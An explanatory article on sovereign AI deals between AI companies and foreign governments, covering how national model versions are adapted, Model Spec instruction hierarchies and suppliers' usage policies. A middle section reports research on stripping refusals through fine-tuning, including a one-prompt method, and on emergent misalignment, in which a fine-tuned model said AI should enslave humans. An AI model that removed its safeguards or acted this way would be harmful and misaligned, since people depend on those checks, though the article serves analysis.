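# Sovereign AI partnerships and national versions of frontier models for foreign governments

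## What a sovereign AI partnership supplies

A sovereign AI partnership is an agreement in which an AI company supplies a foreign government, or a firm that government controls, with computing capacity, access to a model, or a version of a model adapted to the country. Sovereign AI, the wider term, means AI that a state can run, adapt or control to some degree on its own territory and under its own law. Most of the suppliers are American. The most prominent programme, OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025 and has led to deals ranging from a five-year agreement in Abu Dhabi to a memorandum in Chile that requires no spending.

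Most of the contracts are secret, so outsiders rely on company announcements, ministry press releases, newspaper reports and a few published memoranda, which tend to describe the aims at length but give few details of the terms.

### Why governments buy a model instead of building one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes huge numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, and engineers whom every AI company is trying to hire. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, wrote that the need for computing power and talent confines the top companies to a few places. Stargate, the American data-centre project that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025, has a price tag of $500 billion.

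OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that only a few countries can develop a frontier model, so the practical question for the rest is how to adapt someone else's. OpenAI has an interest in that view because it sells adaptation, but the premise is hard to fault.

A government can still build a smaller model. Chile leads Latam-GPT, a project to develop a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, and Costa Rica has joined it, according to El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project*. The Chilean science ministry that signed Costa Rica up later signed with OpenAI too, so a government can evidently do both. A government can also download a model released for anyone to use, such as those from DeepSeek and other Chinese firms.

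OpenAI tells governments inclined to wait that waiting costs money. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who now runs OpenAI for Countries, made this case in January 2026. His essay, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), reports that the typical "power user" draws on about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as the typical user, and that some countries use three times as much per person as others. OpenAI's accompanying report, *Ending the Capability Overhang*, puts power users at the 95th percentile and typical users at the 50th. These figures measure how heavily people use OpenAI's own product. Osborne adds that the differences already produce real productivity gains, which a finance ministry would care about, but the essay gives no figures for those gains.

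### What "sovereign" can mean

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model without asking the supplier. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and it needs chips every time somebody asks a question. Post-training is further training of a finished base model, and it shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. A principal is a party whose instructions a model is built to follow. A national deployment usually has three: the company that made the model, the ministry or firm that deploys it, and the citizen typing the question.

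In its most modest sense, "sovereign" means that a government's records, and its citizens' conversations with a chatbot, stay on servers inside the country. OpenAI offers this, but Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford University, doubts that it is worth much. In her Financial Times opinion piece, *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*, she points to the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American investigators compel an American company, by warrant or subpoena, to hand over data it stores in other countries. Storing data at home therefore does not by itself keep it under home jurisdiction. Schaake calls this a "critical backdoor" in every such deal. That seems too strong, because a warrant reaches only data the company can retrieve, which depends on who runs the servers and what they keep.

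Other governments use "sovereign" to mean that the model runs on machines in their own country. In Abu Dhabi, a pilot that helps officials check permit applications runs on chips in UAE data centres, through what *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls OpenAI's local inference service. Machines need access to a model's weights to run it, so local inference presumably puts a copy of the weights in the UAE, though this is a deduction from how inference works and not a published term. A local copy does not mean that the UAE possesses the model in any useful sense, because OpenAI can still decide from abroad who has access to it. In a security paper of May 2025, OpenAI promised that no individual or entity would gain access to its models without its direct approval, and it listed hardware-backed security and cryptography among its safeguards.

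OpenAI mostly uses "sovereign" to describe a national version, meaning a model adapted to one country's language, law or official outlook. It reports that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us". Its example is a version of ChatGPT for students, piloted in Estonia, that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. A UAE version of ChatGPT is also a national version. A country can have such a model without owning any chips, and the supplier decides how far the adaptation may go. OpenAI allows localisation to affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts that ChatGPT presents.

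Sovereignty in its most demanding sense means possessing the model's weights. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, will host models from the American start-up Reflection AI on infrastructure in the kingdom, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). The models are open-weight, meaning Reflection AI publishes the weights. If Reflection AI went bankrupt or fell out with the Saudi government, Humain could keep running its copy, but it would not get the next model and would still need chips.

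"Sovereign" in a press release can mean any one of these things, so it is worth checking which the deal includes. Data residency is the easiest for a supplier to grant. A supplier such as OpenAI has most reason to keep the weights of its best model, because they are its product and keeping them lets it enforce its rules.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) announced the programme on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, with a first target of ten projects. It offered to help build data centres inside partner countries, which would keep data in the country and make models easier to customise. Citizens would get a customised ChatGPT, with the stated aim of improving health care, education and public services. OpenAI would continue investing in security, including the physical security of the sites, and would raise a fund for local start-ups from its own and local capital. In return,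 partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI said the programme would run "in coordination with the US government".

Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that OpenAI would work with Washington to determine where the technology could go, because the US government has export-control powers. Countries would help pay for the infrastructure. In a launch interview for the article, Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said there would be no standard deal and that some places might only want "an inference model for a specific purpose". Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world*, quoting the Financial Times, said each foreign project would be funded by its own "bespoke group of partners".

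In the security paper that followed ten days later, OpenAI stated its priorities more bluntly. It named three guiding principles: to extend its technological lead, to build an international coalition around American-built "democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. None of the three concerns the partner country's independence. OpenAI also said that some advanced models may carry risks that make them unsuitable for certain deployment environments, so it will evaluate the risk before each deployment of a new model. A partner with a finished data centre could therefore have the newest model delayed or withheld.

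The launch slogan was "democratic AI", which people have argued about ever since. OpenAI defined it as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles" and gave three examples: people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, the prevention of government use of AI to amass control, and a competitive free market. The first partner was the UAE, with a data-centre campus called Stargate UAE. Schaake objects in the Financial Times piece that the UAE is not democratic. Freedom House, which scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, gives the UAE 18 out of 100, and the US State Department has documented political prisoners and widespread censorship there.

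Whether this is a contradiction depends on whether "democratic" describes how the customer will use the system or where the technology comes from. On the first reading, the UAE is a very odd choice of first customer. On the second, which the security paper's phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI" suggests, selling to an autocracy is consistent with the slogan because the alternative on offer is a Chinese system, but the slogan then puts no limit on who can buy. The launch text supports both readings. Its line about governments amassing control only makes sense as a limit on customers, and that limit would need enforceable terms.

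By early 2026 the emphasis had moved from building data centres to using AI. RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* reported that OpenAI still wanted governments to build more data centres when Osborne was courting officials at Davos, but the new initiatives covered education, health, skills training, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-up accelerators. The first education partners Osborne listed were Estonia, the UAE, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and CRUI, the conference of Italian university rectors. Most of these arrangements need no new data centre, so they are quicker to sign and much easier to leave.

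Building the infrastructure has proved difficult. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, saying it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed. The plan had been to install 8,000 Nvidia chips in the north east of England, rising to 31,000. *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026) reports that British industry pays roughly four times as much for electricity as American industry. By September, Osborne was promoting Canada instead.

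### From a handshake to a five-year deal

OpenAI for Chile shows how little a partnership can contain. Science minister Ximena Lincolao signed the memorandum with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in California on 16 November 2026. The two sides will explore using AI in the science ministry's paperwork, train civil servants, and offer start-ups technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will then set goals and write a first work plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the pact is non-binding, and OpenAI says it "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". OpenAI also credits support from a US Commerce Department export programme in its announcement.

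Even so, the memorandum drew political criticism. CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* reports that Gael Yeomans, who leads the opposition party Frente Amplio, accused the minister of signing behind the country's back with no clarity on personal data. Members of parliament asked why the ministry had chosen this company. The comptroller general, who reviews whether government acts are legal, gave the ministry ten days to hand over its documents. Lincolao replied that the agreement involves no data sharing and no purchase, and that any later commercial relationship would go through public tender.

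Lincolao is right on the text as described, but the critics have a better case about what comes next. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first stage is free and that public bodies will pay if they then develop specific projects. One observer quoted in Fortune compared OpenAI's international push to how the big cloud companies grew, by "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". A tender is a safeguard against that, but a weaker one if the officials who write the specification have spent a year learning a single supplier's tools. Nobody can yet say how this will go in Chile, because the ministry and OpenAI have left the use cases, the resources and the conditions of access to later agreements.

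Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI on 2 November 2026. A pilot for food import permits is already running, with officials making the final decisions. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use the models for investment analysis. Inception42, a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools, as Stanciuc reports.

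Who provides the money varies between partnerships. In Singapore, the supplier does. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million, centred on an applied AI laboratory, according to a release from the digital ministry, MDDI. In Argentina, OpenAI is the prospective customer. It signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia with a projected investment of $25 billion, but it puts in nothing upfront and will buy computing capacity only after construction, according to New Energy Events' *OpenAI signs letter of intent for data center in Patagonia*. Malta's citizens get free subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus. The British government published its full agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which sets out "shared intent".

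| Recipient | Supplier | What is delivered | Who hosts it | Terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | Permit checks, investment analysis, model access | UAE data centres (permit pilot) | Announcement |
| Chile | OpenAI | Staff training, start-up mentoring | Undecided | Outline; access terms to follow |
| United Kingdom | OpenAI | Statement of shared intent | None fixed | Full text |
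| Singapore | OpenAI | Applied AI lab, training, wider access | Lab in Singapore | Official summary |
| Estonia | OpenAI | ChatGPT adapted for students (pilot) | Not named | OpenAI's description |
| Argentina | OpenAI | Planned data centre in Patagonia | Sur Energy leads the project | Press reports |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Reflection AI | Open-weight models | Humain, in the kingdom | Announcement |
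| Chile (185 start-ups) | ElevenLabs | Voice AI | Not named | Minister's account |

The Argentine entry fits the label least well, because a data centre in Argentina whose main customer is OpenAI does not necessarily give the Argentine state the right to use or direct the machines.

### Where control sits

How much say a government has depends on five things, which different parties control. The supplier largely sets the model's behaviour, through post-training and rules about whose instructions override whose. The supplier's usage policy is a contract with the customer that covers both what the model will produce and what people do with its answers. The US government issues the export licences that let controlled chips leave the country, often with conditions attached. The data centre's operator, which may be the supplier, a local firm or a state company, runs the machines and may be able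 to see who is using them and for what. Both the supplier and the operator can cut off the service, and Schaake worries in the Financial Times that the US government could make an American company do so during a negotiation about something else.

Open weights change this arrangement more than a local data centre does. Humain could retrain a Reflection AI model to refuse fewer requests, whatever the licence terms, and Reflection AI would have no technical way to stop it and might not even notice. If the model runs on American chips, the export licence for those chips is then the main control that anyone outside the kingdom still has. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI also keeps control over the model, if its security paper describes the practice there.

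## How a national version is made and what it may change

The cheapest way for a supplier to adapt a model to a country is to give it a page of written instructions, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Methods that cost more include giving the model local documents to consult, screening its answers, and training it further. The most expensive is to train a new model on data the country has chosen. Who can make or undo a change often matters more to a government than how extensive the change is.

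| Method | What it can change | Cost | Who controls it if the supplier keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Tone, language, role, permitted topics, point of view | Almost nothing | Both, but the supplier's instructions win |
| Retrieval from local documents | The facts, laws and curricula behind the answers | Upkeep of a document library | Mostly the customer |
| Output filters | What reaches the user | An extra check on each answer, and some wrongly blocked ones | Whoever runs the service |
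| Post-training | Dialect, habits, refusals, default political stance | Far less than a new model, plus examples and testing | The supplier |
| Training from scratch | Everything | Out of reach for most states at the frontier | Whoever trains the model |

### From instructions to a new model

System instructions are text that the model reads before the user's question. They can make it write in Estonian, act as a tax adviser or avoid certain subjects. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, defines five levels of authority for instructions in its 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec, and no message can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, but they can vary with the product or the user's age. Developer instructions rank third and come from the customer who builds a service on the model.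 User instructions rank fourth. Guidelines rank lowest and are weak defaults that context alone can override.

When instructions conflict, the model should gather all that might apply, discard any that clash with a higher level or that a later instruction at the same level replaces, and follow the rest. For example, a ministry might build a chatbot on family law and tell it to discuss nothing else. The chatbot will decline a citizen's question about income tax, because the ministry outranks the citizen. It should also refuse if the ministry asks for help with a nerve agent, because a root rule outranks the ministry.

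OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the developer's messages. The company can also insert its own system messages without the developer knowing they exist. A ministry could therefore run a chatbot it calls sovereign under instructions it has never read.

Retrieval adds knowledge by searching a library for passages that bear on the question and putting them into the model's input, so the model can answer from a regulation that came into force last week. The Abu Dhabi permit pilot seems to use a related method. According to Stanciuc, the government converts its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it. Choosing the documents gives the customer real control. A history tutor that can consult only the education ministry's textbooks will mostly teach the ministry's version of history. But under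 the Spec, instructions in quoted text and search results have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

An output filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the question or the answer and blocks or replaces whatever its operator has set it to catch. It doesn't change the main model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as covering the model and not the entire product, so a filter that a local operator adds seems to fall outside it. Filters are crude, because they catch words and topics more easily than arguments. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) points out that language models are also harder to censor than social media. Their answers are somewhat unpredictable, and users can sometimes talk a model out of its restrictions, which is called "jailbreaking".

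Post-training changes the model itself. The trainer shows the model example questions with the desired answers, or scores the model's attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely. The model then needs no instruction to answer that way, and reading its prompt won't reveal the change. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets this way because retraining the whole model would cost too much. A person familiar with the technique said that subtle tweaks can make better use of dialect samples in the original training data. In other words, the model was already trained on a fair amount of Gulf Arabic, and post-training gets it to write in that dialect.

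Albergotti describes the technique as adding "new layers". That may be loose wording, but the description resembles a common method called low-rank adaptation. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. Low-rank adaptation freezes a grid *W*, trains two thin grids *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* and *A* are each 16 numbers across on their short side (a rank of 16), together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. A supplier using this method could keep one base model and attach a small add-on for each country.

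Only training from scratch lets a state choose what the model initially learns. Albergotti writes that the UAE has tried for years to develop models that handle Arabic well and reflect local values. But a government that wants frontier performance nearly always has to settle for the other methods, usually in combination.

### Further training and refusals

A model's refusals come largely from post-training, so more post-training can weaken them, even by accident. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They took a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight chat model, and trained it further on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. Training a national version on polite questions and answers in Gulf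 Arabic, which are the same sort of material, could also weaken its refusals.

Deliberately removing most of a model's refusals can take as little as one training prompt. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft used one that asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. The model wrote several answers, a second model scored them for how fully they complied, and the training favoured the higher-scoring answers. The team tried this on 15 open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had complied with 13% of the requests in a benchmark covering 44 categories of harm. After the training it complied with 93% and kept most of its general ability. A state with a copy of the weights and a competent engineer could do the same in about an afternoon.

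Betley and colleagues (2025) found a stranger side effect, which they called *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security holes without disclosing them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about intent as well as from the code. Nobody knows whether training a model to conceal things from its users on a government's behalf would affect its other behavior in a similar way, but the possibility is a reason to test a national version on much more than the topics its customer cares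 about.

These are attacks and laboratory set-ups. A supplier such as OpenAI is in a much better position because it can mix refusal examples into the dialect training and test the result before anyone uses it. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that training which inadvertently teaches the wrong behaviour is among the reasons its models fall short of the Spec. Alongside that admission, it released Model Spec Evals, a suite of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. If OpenAI ran the suite on both a national version and the ordinary model and published the scores, outsiders could see whether the adaptation had made the model follow the Spec less closely.

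### The UAE version of ChatGPT

The best-known national version, a ChatGPT for the UAE, may never have been released. Albergotti reported in Semafor on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI was working on it with G42.

The claims in Semafor's report are not equally well sourced. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's use. People familiar with the matter said it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The claim that attracted the most attention, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, comes from one person who had worked on the project. It is a second-hand account of what the customer wanted while the two sides were still working out the details, and it does not show that OpenAI agreed.

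The general public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, minus content that Emirati law prohibits. OpenAI planned to tell users when they ran into such a restriction. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request breaks the law. The report mentions no such notice for the government's version.

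The changes the Emiratis want call for different methods. The dialect needs post-training, or at least benefits from it. Filters and instructions are well suited to speech restrictions. A political line is technically the easiest to add, since a developer message such as "present the government's position on foreign policy" would produce most of the effect. Post-training would make the line more consistent and much harder to notice.

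If a government gives its officials a chatbot that agrees with it, the slant can reach people who have never used the software, because officials write speeches, school materials and replies to citizens. A government can also have an innocent reason to want such a chatbot. A foreign ministry's drafting assistant ought to know and use the ministry's positions, as a press officer would. The problem arises when the same assistant answers a factual question, such as one about prison conditions, with the ministry's position and the official takes the answer as fact.

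Albergotti thinks governments will find AI much harder to control than social media, because small open models can run on a phone and dissidents can share their own versions. This is a good argument about citizens, but it applies less to civil servants, who use what their department has installed.

It is hard to establish what has happened to the project since. Four days after the Semafor report, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it would develop AI for core government operations with Inception, a G42 company, starting with procurement and human resources. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official later said the emirate's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026, which fits Semafor's timing. The November agreements followed, but the permit pilot runs with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture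 and Food Safety Authority, and Stanciuc's description of it does not suggest a political outlook.

Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced the release of a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE. The project may have become the permit system, gone into service unannounced, or lapsed. It could also come back under the five-year agreement with Inception42, which includes jointly building AI products for large Emirati organisations.

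The UAE also has some financial leverage. MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion, and by February Altman was seeking a further $50 billion, Albergotti writes. The November deals came while OpenAI wanted help from Middle Eastern investors with another large funding round, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). OpenAI would therefore be asking for money from some of the people whose requests it might have to refuse, though none of this shows that investment bought a concession on content.

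### How a political slant gets into a model

A model can pick up a state's outlook without the supplier intending it, because the text available in a language may already lean that way. *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight et al., 2025) traces this process for Chinese state media. The researchers found large quantities of it in open Chinese-language training data. When they trained an open-weight model further on state propaganda, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

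The extra training is the most useful part of that study for judging national versions, because the researchers changed the training material and the answers changed. A difference between Chinese and English answers alone could come from culture or from how people phrase things. Arabic differs from Chinese because more than twenty countries publish in it and their governments disagree with each other, but text in one country's dialect or about its institutions comes from a narrower range of sources. If OpenAI took its examples for a UAE version mainly from Emirati media, which work under tight restrictions, the model could learn some of the government's positions along with the dialect.

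The company's choices can matter more than the language. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. The gap remained when the researchers asked in English. This suggests that the main cause is deliberate restrictions, which Chinese regulation requires of companies, rather than the training data.

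Post-training can also remove a political line from a model. Early in 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and built a training set of about 40,000 prompts around them. It could do this because DeepSeek publishes its weights. If OpenAI tuned a version for the UAE and kept the weights private, outsiders could not retrain it this way, and could study it only if someone gave them access.

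### The Estonian pilot

OpenAI published its localisation rules on the day the Semafor report appeared. Its example was the Estonian student pilot, with its local curriculum. The only other hint of the UAE project was OpenAI's remark that it was exploring pilots with other countries.

OpenAI runs the Estonian pilot as part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions. The company does not explain how it adapted ChatGPT for the pilot. Instructions and retrieval would be enough for most of the adaptation. OpenAI could put the curriculum in a document library and instruct the model to guide a pupil towards the answer before giving it.

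Estonia's version for schools carries political views, as the Emirati version does, because a national curriculum contains them. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government disputes. A ChatGPT that follows the Estonian curriculum will present Estonia's position, which the historical evidence supports in this case. Whether a national version still answers directly and honestly when a user asks what the other side claims or what evidence exists is therefore a more useful test than whether it reflects a government's outlook. Estonian students can also check the model's answers against a free press, which Emirati officials cannot do at home.

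### What OpenAI's localisation rules promise

The rules fall into two groups that differ in which products they cover. The first group, the red-line principles, applies to every deployment of OpenAI's models, and the February post expressly includes OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI commits not to let its models enable severe harms, including violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It also commits not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes, and to safeguard users' privacy.

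The red lines are promises about how a model will be used, and the model's refusals can only partly enforce them. OpenAI acknowledges that a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about how its answer will be used. Mass surveillance consists largely of routine tasks, such as translating a message or summarising a file, that look harmless individually. OpenAI therefore also needs its usage policies and some way to monitor customers to enforce a red line against a government.

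The other group of promises concerns what consumers see in products that OpenAI provides to them directly, such as the public ChatGPT. It includes the rule that localisation must not change the balance of facts. If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, the model must indicate in each affected response what type of information was removed and why, though it need not reveal the content. OpenAI will also identify any information it adds, so it evidently expects some governments to want additions as well as cuts.

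In the 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI promises that localisation will never override anything above the guideline level "except as it relates to legal compliance". A law restricting speech can therefore override even the principle of objectivity in the public ChatGPT. The user's protection in that case is the notice that something has been left out, which is still useful because users can then look for the missing information elsewhere.

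### Whether a government-only version escapes the consumer promises

Read literally, OpenAI's consumer promises would not apply to users of a ChatGPT for the UAE government, because civil servants using a tool that their department provides are not consumers in OpenAI's sense. The Spec also covers the two obvious ways a ministry could get the model, whether by building its own service on it or by buying an organisational subscription. OpenAI encourages both kinds of customer to follow the same principles but, subject to its usage policies, does not require them to.

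The Estonian pilot seems to fall into the same category. ChatGPT Edu is an organisational subscription, so on a strict reading, Estonian students rely on their school authorities to keep the facts they receive balanced. OpenAI may well hold its own pilot to the consumer standard anyway, but the formal protection depends on who administers the subscription, so Estonian students have no more of it than Emirati officials do.

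OpenAI justifies the exemption by saying that the principles may not make sense for every organisation. That is fair, since a bank's chatbot doesn't need to explain everything it leaves out. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience, and more generally it trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. These arguments work for companies with customers but are weak for a state. Officials have no competing government to move to if their chatbot is too restrictive, and a citizen who receives a letter drafted with the tool doesn't know there is anything to compare.

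OpenAI's Model Spec does, however, seem to rule out training the government's view into the weights, the most hidden way of carrying out the reported Emirati wish, even in a government-only product. OpenAI says the Spec's rules apply everywhere its models are deployed. Objectivity is one of the Spec's defaults, and OpenAI places it at the user level, where only an explicit instruction can override it. Under the Spec, the model should therefore follow the ministry's instruction to give the government's view, but OpenAI would be departing from its own default if it trained the model to offer that view without any instruction.

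That is an inference from the structure of the Spec, though. OpenAI expressly promises only that it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in first-party deployments like ChatGPT. This covers neither post-training nor a service that somebody else provides. OpenAI also defends overridable defaults by arguing that an explicit instruction keeps a change in factual stance "transparent and legible". That is true when the person asking the question gives the instruction, but an official may never see an instruction that a ministry puts in a developer message.

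The red lines may not fully fill the gap, because the published principles do not say where manipulation begins. A chatbot that systematically misled a whole civil service might count as manipulation at scale, while a drafting tool that openly states official positions would not. Most realistic products would fall somewhere between the two, and OpenAI would have to decide those cases, probably in private and about a paying customer.

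### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026, four days before the Abu Dhabi signings. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same.

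In the 2025 edition, the "Red-line principles" section also contains the consumer promises and the sentence that exempts developers and organisational subscriptions. If the section is unchanged, OpenAI has kept both groups of commitments and the exemption. Explicit instructions can still override user-level principles, so a ministry can probably still order a change of viewpoint.

A change in how OpenAI explains the purpose of its root rules could matter in countries with strict speech laws. By Mowshowitz's account, the explanation now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information or "violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad change, though most of the key elements appear in both editions, and avoiding illegal conduct was already among the purposes in 2025. But where criticising the ruler is a crime, a model that gave more weight to the phrase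 about applicable laws might refuse to help with the criticism, and neither the ministry nor the user could switch off a root-level refusal.

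## What the usage rules forbid a government to do

A supplier's usage policy has to deal with misuse that the model fails to refuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes usage policies from model cards, which list uses outside a model's intended scope but have no legal force. A customer who breaks a usage policy can lose access.

### How the suppliers' rules compare

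OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) apply to all its services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its Claude models. Its effective date is 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, has much shorter rules for its Grok models. Microsoft's code of conduct covers the AI services it sells to organisations, including OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud.

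| Use | OpenAI, 20 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, 12 Nov 2026 | SpaceXSI, 14 Aug 2026 | Microsoft, 1 Apr 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and tracking | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile" private information without authorisation | Not to "target or track a person" without consent | Bans "stalking, doxing"; no clause on state surveillance | Bans "unlawful tracking, surveillance"; ongoing surveillance needs "valid consent" |
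| Biometric identification | Bans "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | Bans "facial recognition" for tracking without consent | No specific clause | Needs Microsoft's approval; further limits on police |
| Predictive policing | No crime prediction "based solely on" traits or profiling | Bans "predictive policing" | No specific clause | No crime-risk assessment "based solely on" profiling |
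| Censorship | No specific clause | No finding content "to censor on behalf of a government organization" | No specific clause | No filtering "in ways that can inflict harm" |
| Influence operations | Bans "foreign or domestic election interference" | Bans "fake personas, accounts, media outlets" | Bans "creating fake accounts" | Bans "automated inauthentic activity" |
| Weapons | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Not to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons" | Bans "weapons of mass destruction" | No specific clause |
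| Offensive cyber operations | Bans "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | No exploiting flaws "without authorization of the system owner" | Bans "espionage, hacking" | Bans "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns" |
| Exceptions for governments | "Case-by-case exceptions" | Contracts with "certain governmental customers" | None published | None general; some uses open to approved customers |

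If a supplier has no specific clause, a general rule may still apply, such as Microsoft's ban on using its services in any manner that can inflict harm.

Anthropic is the strictest of the four on policing. It bars police from using Claude to "make or suggest" decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest, while OpenAI requires a human to review such decisions. A police force that had a model rank suspects and an officer approve each name would break Anthropic's rule but might satisfy OpenAI's, provided the ranking did not rest solely on profiling. Anthropic is also the only one to name government censorship in its rules. It permits content moderation, but the two are hard to tell apart when the state owns the platform or writes its rules.

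Microsoft restricts facial recognition less for foreign police than for American police. It bars American state and local police from using its services for facial recognition, but bars police elsewhere only from using them for real-time recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn ones, in uncontrolled settings. A foreign force could apparently match faces in stored pictures if Microsoft approved.

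For a police force or an intelligence agency, OpenAI's individual bans matter less than an approval requirement it added to the policy in October. Customers may not use its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI can also waive other restrictions for a particular partner, but only for the approved use. A defence ministry can therefore try to negotiate an exemption from the public ban on weapons work.

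OpenAI's national security principles, published in July 2026, determine what it will approve. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade legal obligations and oversight. It does not rule out intelligence work, criminal investigations or offensive military operations, and it gives "heightened scrutiny" to systems that automate much of the choice of targets. The surveillance ban covers a government's "own population or other people within its jurisdiction". It therefore does not cover mass surveillance of foreigners abroad, and it is unclear whether it covers a government's own exiles.

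SpaceXSI's policy contains little that would restrict a security ministry. It bans espionage, but lists it with defrauding and spamming among illegal or abusive activities, so the ban seems aimed at private wrongdoers. In *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025), xAI announced that it would deploy Grok across Saudi Arabia with Humain, the state-backed AI company, and supply "every public and private entity" with decision-making tools. The announcement mentions no restrictions on use.

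The French company Mistral AI probably has more government business of this kind than any other European supplier. Its *Usage Policy*, in the version that ConductAtlas (2026) dates to 5 May 2026, bars content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". Yet the French armed forces have a three-year agreement with the company for models and assistants, some of which will run on the military's own premises, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026).

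The explanation seems to be where the model runs. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers to follow the usage policy when they use the products on Mistral's own infrastructure, and a machine-written ConductAtlas summary concludes that the policy does not cover deployments on the customer's infrastructure. SpaceWar reported in May 2026 that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had described the company's responsibility as choosing whom to work with, while guaranteeing customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". This approach relies almost entirely on the choice of customer. It may be defensible for a French company selling to the French army, but it offers little protection if a customer's government changes.

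### When the law permits the abuse

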